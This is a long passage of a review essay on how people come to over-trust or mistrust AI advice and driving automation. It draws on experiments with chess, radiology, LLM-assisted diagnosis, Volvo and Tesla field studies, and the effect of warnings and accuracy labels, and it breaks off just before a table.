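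If she trusted the AI more, she might switch in 90% of the first kind of case but keep her own answer in only 20% of the second. The table shows her final score out of 100 with this AI and with a worse one that is right half the time.

| What she does | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 60 | 60 |
| Switches 75%, keeps 50% | 78 | 60 |
| Switches 90%, keeps 20% | 79 | 54 |
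| Always follows the AI | 80 | 50 |

Trusting the better AI more slightly improves a user's score, even though she abandons more of her own right answers. If she keeps the same habits with the worse AI, she scores lower than she would have alone, and she couldn't have predicted this from her results with the better one.

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, calculated both measures from the published data of earlier experiments. In one, 244 people made judgements about art with advice that was wrong in 5 of 24 cases. They switched to the AI's right answer 31% of the time and kept their own right answer 67% of the time. In the other, 223 people with an average of 15 years' experience in dermatology did a similar task with medical cases. They switched to the AI's right answer 10% of the time and kept their own 85% of the time.

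Participants ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. When the AI was wrong, its advice still reduced the share of right answers, from 51% to 34% in art and from 51% to 44% in dermatology. In the art experiment, people who did well when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (correlation −0.42), so some of them were probably sceptical of everything it suggested.

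Judging their own performance more accurately doesn't necessarily help people correct an AI's mistakes. In a third experiment that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial on logical reasoning helped people who had misjudged their own scores estimate them more accurately. But it made no detectable difference to how often people reached the right answer when the AI was wrong.

### A chess adviser that got worse

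The most direct test of what happens after an AI performs well for a while comes from chess. Liu used data from 100 people who each made 30 chess decisions, choosing a move before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. For one group, the AI was right 80% of the time for the first 20 decisions and 20% of the time for the last ten. The other group got the bad advice first.

In the group whose AI got worse, 70% of final moves were good during decisions 11 to 20, but only 21% were good over the next five decisions. The share rose to 33% over the last five, and this improvement of 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 19) suggests that people began to adapt within ten decisions. The quality of the moves people chose before seeing the AI's suggestion hardly changed, so harder positions don't explain the drop.

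Liu describes this as partial adaptation. Among the 48 people who had done well enough at first for a meaningful comparison, only four got back to 90% of their earlier performance. But that earlier performance depended on good advice from the AI, so even someone who spotted the change immediately and ignored the AI from then on would have dropped back to her own level of chess.

A rough calculation suggests that standard was low. If people followed the AI equally often just before and just after the change, and their chess skill stayed the same throughout, the fall from 70% to 21% implies that they followed it about 81% of the time and that about 24% of their other moves were good. Ignoring the AI completely would then have raised their score after the change by only about 3 percentage points, and most of the fall would have come from losing good advice rather than from trusting bad advice.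 The 33% they reached at the end would be better than most of them could have managed alone.

Comparing each person's first and final moves after the change would separate the two effects, as Liu did for art and dermatology. Researchers could also compare how often the two groups followed the bad advice. Because the second group had no good run first, this might show whether the good run made people more credulous.

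### Doctors given wrong advice

Doctors should be harder to mislead than chess novices because they can check the advice against their own knowledge. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

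Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a lot when the suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced group misrated more than half of those mammograms. All the radiologists saw the same ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions increased their trust. They might have followed a new medical product just as readily from the start.

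A more recent trial used a language model. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that in the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

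The doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group, compared with 76.1% in the other group.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the recommendations in half of the second group's cases had no errors. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the whole gap came from the other three, where only about 62% of the second group's first-choice diagnoses were right. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, they were right on about 50% of the flawed cases.

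The trial doesn't isolate automation bias, because no group worked without AI. The doctors who saw errors may have done worse partly because they lacked the good advice that the other group had. Even a doctor who spotted every error and ignored the recommendation would have lacked that help. The trial does show that faulty advice can still mislead doctors after a 20-hour course, but it didn't test whether earlier good experience with ChatGPT made them more vulnerable.

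*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred to an AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view (Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics). The teacher asks about inheritance tax because she doesn't know the rules, so she will nearly always see the assistant's answer first.

Similar mistakes happen outside experiments. In one case that Ibrahim and colleagues cite, lawyers filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a language model had invented. To see how common such incidents are, the researchers took 1,339 reports dated 2015 to 2025 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. They used three language models to classify whether each incident involved people relying on AI without adequate checks, and counted it only if all three classified it that way.

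The number of these incidents rose as AI use spread, and their share of all reported incidents did not fall over the decade. This doesn't show that people have become less careful, because if AI use grew tenfold and people checked as often as before, incidents would probably grow about tenfold too. Journalists may also have become more interested in such stories. To find out whether people have become less careful, researchers would need to know how many answers people accepted without harm.

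### Who checks and who doesn't

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Checking was easy because each page had a button that opened a web search. A browser extension recorded the sites people visited.

Most people either always checked or never did. Eighty-two people visited a website other than an AI tool for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. We would expect this if checking and not checking are both self-sustaining habits, although some people may have skipped checking to finish the survey quickly.

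People with more trust in chatbots checked less. A rough conversion of the paper's statistics suggests that people with average trust visited an ordinary website for about 55% of questions, compared with about 35% for people whose trust was one standard deviation higher. More trusting people were also more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall, trust made no clear difference to accuracy, because the chatbot was right exactly half the time.

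Yazan and colleagues measured trust after the questions, so their results don't establish that trust caused people to check less. Some people may have trusted chatbots less because they had checked and found mistakes. Both could also be true, as in the teacher's example, where low trust leads to checking and checking keeps trust low.

Checking also didn't always help. Visiting ordinary websites did not predict more right answers, but consulting another AI tool did. The researchers chose questions on which search results conflict or mislead, so the first result probably understates the value of, for example, checking a tax rule on an official page. People didn't check less as the session went on, which is some evidence against rapid complacency, although six questions may be too few for complacency to develop.

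*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) has the best evidence here that experience with AI makes people more careful. The researchers asked 283 people to predict whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's prediction, and then made a final choice. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases, but participants got no feedback on whether they had been right themselves.

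Participants who were right at first switched to the AI's wrong answer 32.3% of the time if they had experience with AI, and 40.2% of the time if they didn't. If good experience with AI generally made people credulous, the experienced group should have switched more often.

But the comparison can't show that experience made people more careful. Participants reported their own experience, and the researchers did not assign it at random, so people who choose to use AI may already have differed from the others, perhaps in education or in how readily they change their minds. Some of their experience could also have been bad, such as catching ChatGPT inventing facts, which is a good reason to be wary. In the main statistical analysis, experience by itself had no clear effect on switching. It had a clear effect only when the AI explained its prediction in a paragraph of text. Those explanations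 persuaded people without experience much more often than people with it.

The experienced group was also less likely to accept good advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched 47.1% of the time, compared with 51.0% for the others. About half of their advantage in rejecting bad advice therefore looks like general caution. The other half suggests that they were slightly better at telling good advice from bad. They switched about 15 percentage points more often when the AI was right than when it was wrong, compared with about 11 points for the others.

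Spillner and colleagues also found, by accident, that people read little when an AI agrees with them. They hid an instruction in one of the AI's explanations to test whether participants were paying attention, and 87% of those shown the explanation missed the instruction. In all of those cases, the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice. Across the whole study, people spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. A mistake that a person and an AI both make is therefore especially likely to go uncorrected.

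### A new system and old habits

If the teacher stops checking GOV.UK Chat because it has been right so often, she has become less vigilant with that one system. Trust spillover occurs only if she then trusts the assistant more than she would have without GOV.UK Chat. None of these experiments moved people from a good system to a different one. The chess players and radiologists kept the same adviser while its advice got worse, which is more like an update to a familiar product than a move to a new one.

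A new app might make her alert again because the screen looks different, the official name is gone, and she has no routine for using it. In the flight simulation, people whose automation kept changing stayed more watchful, although the changes were in how well it worked, not how it looked.

Her expectations might also carry over. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people's beliefs about an assistant predicted whether they handed it a question. A 60-point difference in accuracy on one task shifted expectations for the next by only about 5 points. In the checking example, a shift of that size could stop someone who expects 8% of the assistant's answers to be wrong from checking at all, while someone who expects 30% to be wrong would check either way.

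Or she might carry over only the habit of not checking. She could think the assistant is less reliable than GOV.UK Chat and still act on its answer, because she no longer follows links. A survey about trust would not detect this, so researchers would also have to record how often people check a new system's first few answers.

Telling the teacher that the assistant has fewer safeguards could correct a mistaken expectation, but a habit might need an interruption, such as a request to approve each step. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this kind of involvement with 248 people and an AI agent that planned and carried out simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. People who could edit the plan or supervise its execution fixed some of the agent's mistakes, but they also made some good plans worse and found the work more tiring.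 Being involved did not make their trust better match whether the agent had got the task right, possibly because its wrong plans looked plausible.

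## Driver assistance and attention on the road

Like the participants in He and colleagues' experiment, a driver who uses automated steering supervises a system while it acts, but she may have only seconds to catch a mistake. Driving probably also provides the longest field record of the public moving from limited to broader automation. Cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead came first, then systems that also steer, and now driverless taxis. Researchers have filmed people using some of these systems, so there is evidence of what drivers do as well as what they say.

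### Supervised cars and driverless taxis

*New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, explains the standard scale of driving automation. A Level 1 system helps with one part of driving. Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a set speed and slows for the car ahead. A Level 2 system can steer as well, but the driver must keep watching the road. A Level 4 car does all the driving, but only in certain places or conditions.

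Waymo's robotaxis (Level 4) are more automated than Tesla's Autopilot (Level 2), but they are also more tightly constrained, because Waymo decides where its cars drive and can withdraw them from roads they handle badly. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later its cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week.

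Waymo's safety record comes from cars with these limits in place. In the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars still have specific weaknesses. CBT News reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, is looking into school bus violations by Waymo cars. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo completed a software fix.

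A robotaxi therefore resembles GOV.UK Chat in its limited scope and strong safeguards, although it has far more power to act. A Level 2 car can have wider scope. Tesla owners, for example, have used Autopilot on slippery roads against the company's recommendations. A Level 2 car's safeguards can also be weaker, because the main one is the driver. A passenger can safely read a book in a robotaxi, but a driver who reads in a Level 2 car could cause a fatal crash.

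Tesla now offers both driverless cars and cars that need an attentive driver. Its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, began commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). A Tesla owner in Austin could ride in a Cybercab one day and a few days later drive a Tesla that needs her full attention.

### Attention over four weeks

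*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed of the IIHS field studies. The researchers lent Volvo S90s to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had adaptive cruise control and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also steers. Analysts watched video of highway driving and recorded when drivers were eating, grooming, handling a phone or using the car's controls and screen. Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers analysed the drivers in three groups. The table shows the share of time drivers spent doing something distracting in the first two weeks and in the last two.

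| Group | No automation | Adaptive cruise control | Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates (10 people) | 12.1% → 16.8% | 7.6% → 9.8% | 5.7% → 18.8% |
| Between the updates (10 people) | 12.8% → 9.6% | 14.7% → 16.3% | 7.4% → 24.7% |
| After both updates (9 people) | 15.2% → 18.7% | 18.7% → 17.9% | 31.8% → 33.7% |

The 20 people who drove before the second update behaved as if they were learning to trust Pilot Assist. They were less distracted with it than without it at first, but more distracted with it by the end. Getting used to the car or the cameras could explain part of this, since the group that drove before the updates also became more distracted without automation. But that increase was about 5 percentage points, compared with 13 with Pilot Assist.

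The nine people who drove after both updates were distracted about a third of the time from the start. Unlike the others, they had been recruited for their highway mileage, and their training emphasised the benefits of the automation, while the others had heard mostly about its limits. In the journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that driving a lot on roads where the system works well may explain the group's early distraction. The training could also explain it, and the study can't separate the two.

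The study covered 29 people over four weeks, but the analysis included only about 31 hours of driving with Pilot Assist. The 20 people who drove before the second update accounted for less than six of those hours, or about 17 minutes each. In the last two weeks, the ten people who drove between the updates used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in total, so the 24.7% of that time they spent distracted was about nine minutes. Some cautious drivers also tried the system and then stopped using it, which Reagan and colleagues think probably exaggerated the difference between driving with and without it.

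According to an earlier IIHS report, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the chance of a driver seeming disengaged had more than doubled by the end of a month with Pilot Assist. This isn't independent confirmation, because the study behind the report, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (2021), used an earlier version of the data from the ten people who drove before the updates.

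Distraction changed much less with adaptive cruise control than with Pilot Assist, although the same people used both in the same car. They may have judged the two systems separately, but a simpler explanation is that drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to steer, so they can't do much else.

More distraction also doesn't prove overreliance. A driver who eats a sandwich while the car steers may be safer than one who eats while steering herself, and Reagan and colleagues say it is unclear whether partial automation makes driving safer or more dangerous overall. Not every study finds that drivers relax. Reagan and colleagues cite work by McDonnell and colleagues in which drivers had a higher mental workload with partial automation than without it, even after six weeks of practice.

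A month-long study of Tesla's Autopilot shows more clearly how people adapt to a safeguard. According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. The car checked their attention only through a sensor in the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no hands, the car showed a reminder, then gave stronger warnings, then slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

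The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of them, the drivers had at least one hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough. From the first week to the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of stronger warnings fell by 64%. Around the reminders, drivers were looking away, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel more often than before, so the fall in stronger warnings doesn't show that they had become more attentive. They had learned how long they could ignore the road before they had to nudge the wheel.

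The Tesla drivers could see their safeguard working and learn what it required, and some used that knowledge to drive less attentively. GOV.UK Chat's users can't learn to work around its corrections in this way because the corrections are hidden.

### What drivers think the systems can do

In 2019 IIHS gave more than 2,000 drivers the names of five Level 2 systems, without saying who made them or what they could do. Almost half (48%) thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with 33% or fewer for each of the others (Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist). Six per cent thought they could safely take a nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other systems.

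Each person answered questions about two names chosen at random, so the gap probably doesn't come from differences between the people asked. But some of them must have recognised Autopilot as Tesla's, so their answers would reflect what they had heard about Tesla's cars as well as what the word suggests.

IIHS later surveyed about 600 people who regularly used one of three systems, none of which could safely drive a car on its own (*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving*, 2022). Among Cadillac Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

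Names can't fully explain these results, because Autopilot had the most misleading name in the earlier survey but Super Cruise had the most confident users. Cadillac designed Super Cruise for hands-free driving, and its advertisements showed drivers clapping along to a song. Super Cruise also had a camera that checked whether the driver was watching the road. Perhaps people relax more when they expect the car to warn them. The survey of users, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, reports in its abstract that most people felt safer with safeguards such as reminders and lockouts. But the three groups differed in age and sex, and Cadillac buyers may have had different attitudes to begin with.

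The survey also left out people who had tried one of these systems and stopped using it. Many regular users reported having to take over suddenly when the automation did something unexpected. Others may have lost trust and quit after the same experience, so the percentages probably overstate how much confidence people gain from using these systems.

Even attentive drivers may not know when automated steering has switched off. In a separate IIHS experiment, 80 people watched videos filmed from behind the wheel of a Mercedes and said whether its automated steering was active. Most of those without training had trouble telling when it was off. Many of those who had a short introduction to the display could tell, but they often couldn't explain why it had switched off. A driver who misses these moments will overestimate how much of the road the system handles.

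### Tesla's crashes and product names

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use and set aside 489, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were too poor. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of those crashes killed a total of 14 people.

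For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes and at least ten seconds in 19. In a partly different set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

These figures show that inattention contributed to many of the crashes, but not how common it is among drivers, because the data leave out those who saw the hazard and braked in time. If 95% of drivers were watching the road at any moment and nearly all of them avoided the hazard, while the other 5% hit it, almost every crash would involve an inattentive driver. NHTSA also couldn't calculate a reliable crash rate for Autopilot, because Tesla doesn't learn of every crash.

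NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) identifies a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. This resembles miscalibrated trust, but NHTSA inferred it from the crashes and the system's design, not from a survey of drivers. It found that Autopilot combined permissive automation with weak checks on attention, and that the name might lead people to trust it too much. Nothing in the finding suggests that the drivers trusted Autopilot because of their experience with another system.

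Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. In April 2024 the regulator, NHTSA, questioned whether the fix was adequate (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). It listed 20 crashes and noted that owners had to opt in to part of the fix and could easily reverse it. By January 2026 nearly 99% of the cars had the fix (NHTSA, *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838*, 2026). NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion about whether the fix works.

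NHTSA is also investigating how well Tesla's broader system, Full Self-Driving, detects poor visibility and warns the driver about it. It upgraded that investigation in March 2026 and added six recent incidents for analysis (NHTSA, 2026). In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal crashes in federal records that list Autopilot or Full Self-Driving as engaged. These records don't establish that either system caused the crashes.

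In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced a decision that Tesla's names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading because the cars could not drive themselves. The DMV gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". According to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026), Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and kept its licence.

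Tesla is suing to overturn the decision, and there seems to be no ruling yet. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla argues that the DMV showed no evidence that Californian consumers were actually confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing warnings that they need supervision. This argument somewhat weakens the evidence from the 2019 survey, in which people saw only the names, but it applies less to the 2022 survey of owners, who had presumably seen the warnings. However, the 2022 survey can't show how much of the owners' confidence came from the name.

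Tesla has had more success against its customers' lawsuits. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October a US appeals court threw out an order allowing Californian customers to pursue class actions.

### Whether trust passes from one car to another

Nearly all this evidence concerns people getting used to one system. The closest thing to evidence of spillover from one system to another is an on-road experiment by Naujoks, Purucker and Neukum (2016), cited by Reagan and colleagues. Drivers who had already used adaptive cruise control did more side tasks when driving with partial automation. We would expect this if good experience with a limited system made people more relaxed with a broader one.

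But drivers weren't randomly assigned their earlier experience. People who own cars with adaptive cruise control may do more highway driving or like new technology more, and either could make them more willing to take their eyes off the road. The Volvo study can't settle whether the experience itself matters, because 22 of its 29 drivers had never used adaptive cruise control and three more had used it only a couple of times a year.

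Distrust of one carmaker's system may also spread to those of other carmakers. Reagan and colleagues note that consumers became more sceptical of driving automation while the media were covering its failures, some of them fatal. The timing fits the experiments in which one AI system's failure lowered people's expectations of others, but people may also have been disappointed that self-driving cars were taking so long to arrive.

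No published study appears to have measured whether riding with Waymo changes a person's trust in another company's cars. A survey comparing robotaxi riders with non-riders would not be enough to show an effect. Suppose half the people in a city rate their trust in driverless cars at 70 out of 100, the other half rate it at 30, and riding changes nobody's mind. If 40% of the trusting half and 10% of the sceptical half take a robotaxi, riders will report average trust of 62 and non-riders 46. The 16-point gap would come entirely from who chose to ride. Surveying only frequent riders would make the problem worse, because people who had a frightening first ride may never take a second.

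The survey's choice of second system also matters. A Waymo passenger who trusts another company's robotaxi too much might choose a worse taxi, but she doesn't have to supervise the driving in either one. If she trusts her own Level 2 car too much, she might stop watching the road.

Researchers could measure both effects by offering free Waymo rides to a random half of a group of people who own Level 2 cars. Two months later, they could ask everyone how much they trust Waymo, how much they trust a rival robotaxi, and how much they trust their own car's system, and film them driving to measure how closely they watch the road. They would have to compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, because comparing only those who took the rides would bring back the selection problem. If 30% accepted and riding raised trust in the rival by 10 points, the groups would differ by only 3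 points on average. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the study would need about 700 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers could film far fewer people if riding had a large effect on attention, but no existing study gives a good estimate of that effect.

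## Disclosure, labels and public understanding of safeguards

Unlike the attention check in the Tesla drivers' cars, most of a chatbot's safeguards are hidden from users, so the retired teacher can take them into account only if somebody tells her they exist. How much a notice would help depends on what people already believe and whether reading it changes their behavior.

### What people believe about protection

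No published survey appears to cover whether people can tell an AI model from the products built on it, or know which safeguards a product has. The closest evidence is about regulation, companies and personal data.

In July 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, surveyed 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or would consider buying some in the next year. According to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% mistakenly expected compensation if AI advice went wrong.

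Whether the FCA regulates an AI tool depends on the product. It doesn't regulate general chatbots, but a tool set up specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. Someone who rightly expects protection when using an investment firm's AI adviser could be wrong to expect it when she asks ChatGPT the same question.

People can know that AI makes mistakes and still wrongly believe that the information it gives is regulated. In the same survey, 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information, so at least 17% must have held both beliefs. The survey didn't cover where people got their beliefs, so it can't show whether experience with regulated products influenced them.

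Other people don't know whether the law protects their data. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), an interview study of people who used general chatbots for mental health, one participant hoped that laws would stop companies from sharing personal information but wasn't sure that any did.

Americans don't seem to take companies' good conduct for granted. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that 49% of adults used chatbots, and The Next Web reports that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. But a person can doubt the industry and still assume that the app on her phone has passed some kind of inspection.

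Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, had 21 Americans go through the steps of booking a hotel with Google's Gemini and with ChatGPT, then draw where their information went. For Gemini, eight people extended their opinion of Google to the chatbot, four judged the two separately, and nine left Google out. For ChatGPT, all 21 left out its maker, OpenAI.

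Someone who doesn't picture the company behind a chatbot probably doesn't picture a model that several companies share. But the interviews were about personal data, not accuracy, and most took place when Gemini was still called Bard.

People can also draw the wrong conclusion from a safeguard they do understand. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) found that even participants who understood local processing, which keeps data on the user's device, assumed it made the chatbot less capable. If the teacher thinks about accuracy safeguards the same way, learning that GOV.UK Chat is restricted could make her expect more from an unrestricted assistant.

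### Whether understanding lowers trust

Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, asked 115 students at the University of Edinburgh to rate their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5. The 69 who said they didn't understand how large language models work, or weren't sure, gave an average rating of 3.35, compared with 3.06 among the 46 who said they did understand. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

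Trust differed more with frequency of use. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week gave it 3.43, compared with 2.85 for the rest. We would expect this gap if good experience raises trust, but also if people who trust ChatGPT choose to use it more.

Technical knowledge probably wasn't what made students wary. The computer science students, who made up two-thirds of the sample, trusted ChatGPT slightly more than the other students did (3.29 compared with 3.11), though the difference could easily be due to chance. The students who claimed to understand language models may have differed from the others in some other way, such as having been misled by an invented reference.

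The evidence on AI literacy is also mixed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how people handle AI errors, cites work by Tully and colleagues in which people with lower AI literacy were more receptive to AI because it seemed more magical to them. In the three-task experiment by Biswas and colleagues, however, people who rated their own AI literacy higher tended to expect more of the assistant from the start.

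These results could both be right if the questions measure different things. A person who rates her AI literacy highly may be reporting that she is comfortable using AI, and people who are comfortable with it tend to like it. Neither kind of question covers safeguards. A computer science student could explain how a model predicts the next word without knowing that a second model checks GOV.UK Chat's answers.

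### General warnings

A good notice would lower trust only where a system is weak. Lowering trust in everything replaces one mistake with another. In the earlier worked example, the guarded system was right 98.5% of the time and the less constrained one 85%, but a person who carried her trust over in full expected 94% from both. A warning that lowered both estimates by 9 points would correct her view of the less constrained system, but she would then underrate the guarded one by 13.5 points instead of 4.5. Her combined error would still be 13.5 points.

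The most common warning, that a chatbot can make mistakes, may not make people less likely to follow its advice. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three cases, each of which fitted two diagnoses. After choosing one, students saw an argument for the other, attributed to ChatGPT. Half of the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

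The trial is less conclusive than its title suggests. Its 95% confidence interval is wide enough that the warning could have cut changes from 15% to about 8%, or doubled them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice little weight to begin with, so there was little trust for a warning to reduce. Because the cases were ambiguous, nobody could judge whether students were right to ignore the advice.

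Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran a better test, because they knew which advice was good. They asked 400 Americans to answer logic questions from a law school entrance exam and estimate the number of objects in pictures. Participants answered once, saw advice from ChatGPT, half of it good and half bad, and then answered again.

Some participants got the advice alone. Others got it with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their problem, got it with the model's lower-confidence words highlighted, or saw only the reasoning, without the final answer. The table shows how often people followed advice that would have improved their answer (good) and advice that wouldn't have (bad). For estimates, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it.

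| Version of the advice | Logic, good | Logic, bad | Estimates, good | Estimates, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| No final answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the logic questions, the reminder led people to follow bad advice less often and good advice at least as often, as a good notice should. But this was one of 36 comparisons in the experiment, and the result did not recur on the estimation questions. There, the reminder seems to have reduced reliance on good and bad advice by similar amounts, and neither change was statistically significant.

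Participants also couldn't follow the reminder, because Bo and colleagues had asked them not to consult other sources. As *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out, people using a chatbot at home can quickly check a fact elsewhere, so a reminder might have more effect there. It might also have less, because people stop noticing a message that appears under every answer.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger warning, designed to lower people's trust in AI as a source. According to Blanchard and colleagues, it made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular false claims. With a warning like this, the teacher would trust good answers less without being better protected from bad ones.

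### Uncertainty shown with each answer

Highlighting uncertain words seems a more precise remedy, since most of an answer stays unmarked. Bo and colleagues marked words or parts of words in red if the model gave them a probability below about 37% when generating them, and in pink if the probability was between 37% and 61%.

On the logic questions, people followed bad advice 38% of the time with highlighting, down from 56%. They also seem to have followed good advice less often (52%, down from 66%), though that drop could be due to chance. They rated ChatGPT less accurate and less helpful. They also gained more confidence when they wrongly followed or rejected advice than when they chose correctly.

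One likely reason is that these probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. A model may assign similar probabilities to "about" and "roughly", then assign a high probability to the wrong tax threshold.

An AI's expressions of uncertainty help more when they reflect its real accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues review experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording of an AI's explanations matched the model's internal confidence. The review also describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

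This kind of remedy has a big advantage against trust spillover because the teacher wouldn't need to know anything about GOV.UK Chat's safeguards. If the general assistant accurately marked its doubtful claims, she could start with too much trust and still see which parts of the inheritance tax plan to check. But if only GOV.UK Chat marked its doubtful claims, the assistant's unmarked answers might look more certain by comparison.

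### Accuracy figures in a market of good and bad systems

Telling people where a system tends to fail has produced some of the most encouraging results. Blanchard and colleagues report that Cabrera and colleagues gave people short descriptions of an AI's typical mistakes in three subject areas, and that these helped people spot errors and rely on the AI more appropriately. But someone first has to find out where the system fails, which is harder for a general assistant than for a single-purpose tool.

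Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, tested accuracy labels in a simulated market. They started from an old problem in economics. If buyers can't tell a good used car from a bad one (a "lemon"), they will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling and average quality falls. The same could happen to AI safeguards, because a company gets little credit for paying for careful checking if users can't see the difference.

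The experiment kept prices fixed, so it tested only how buyers behave. Each of 330 people made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. Each time, they could decide themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. The ten systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

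Some participants saw no information about the systems. Others saw a label showing whether each system had scored high or low in an accuracy test. All the good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the lemons, which performed badly in use. The table compares how much the label did help with how much it should have, calculated from those numbers.

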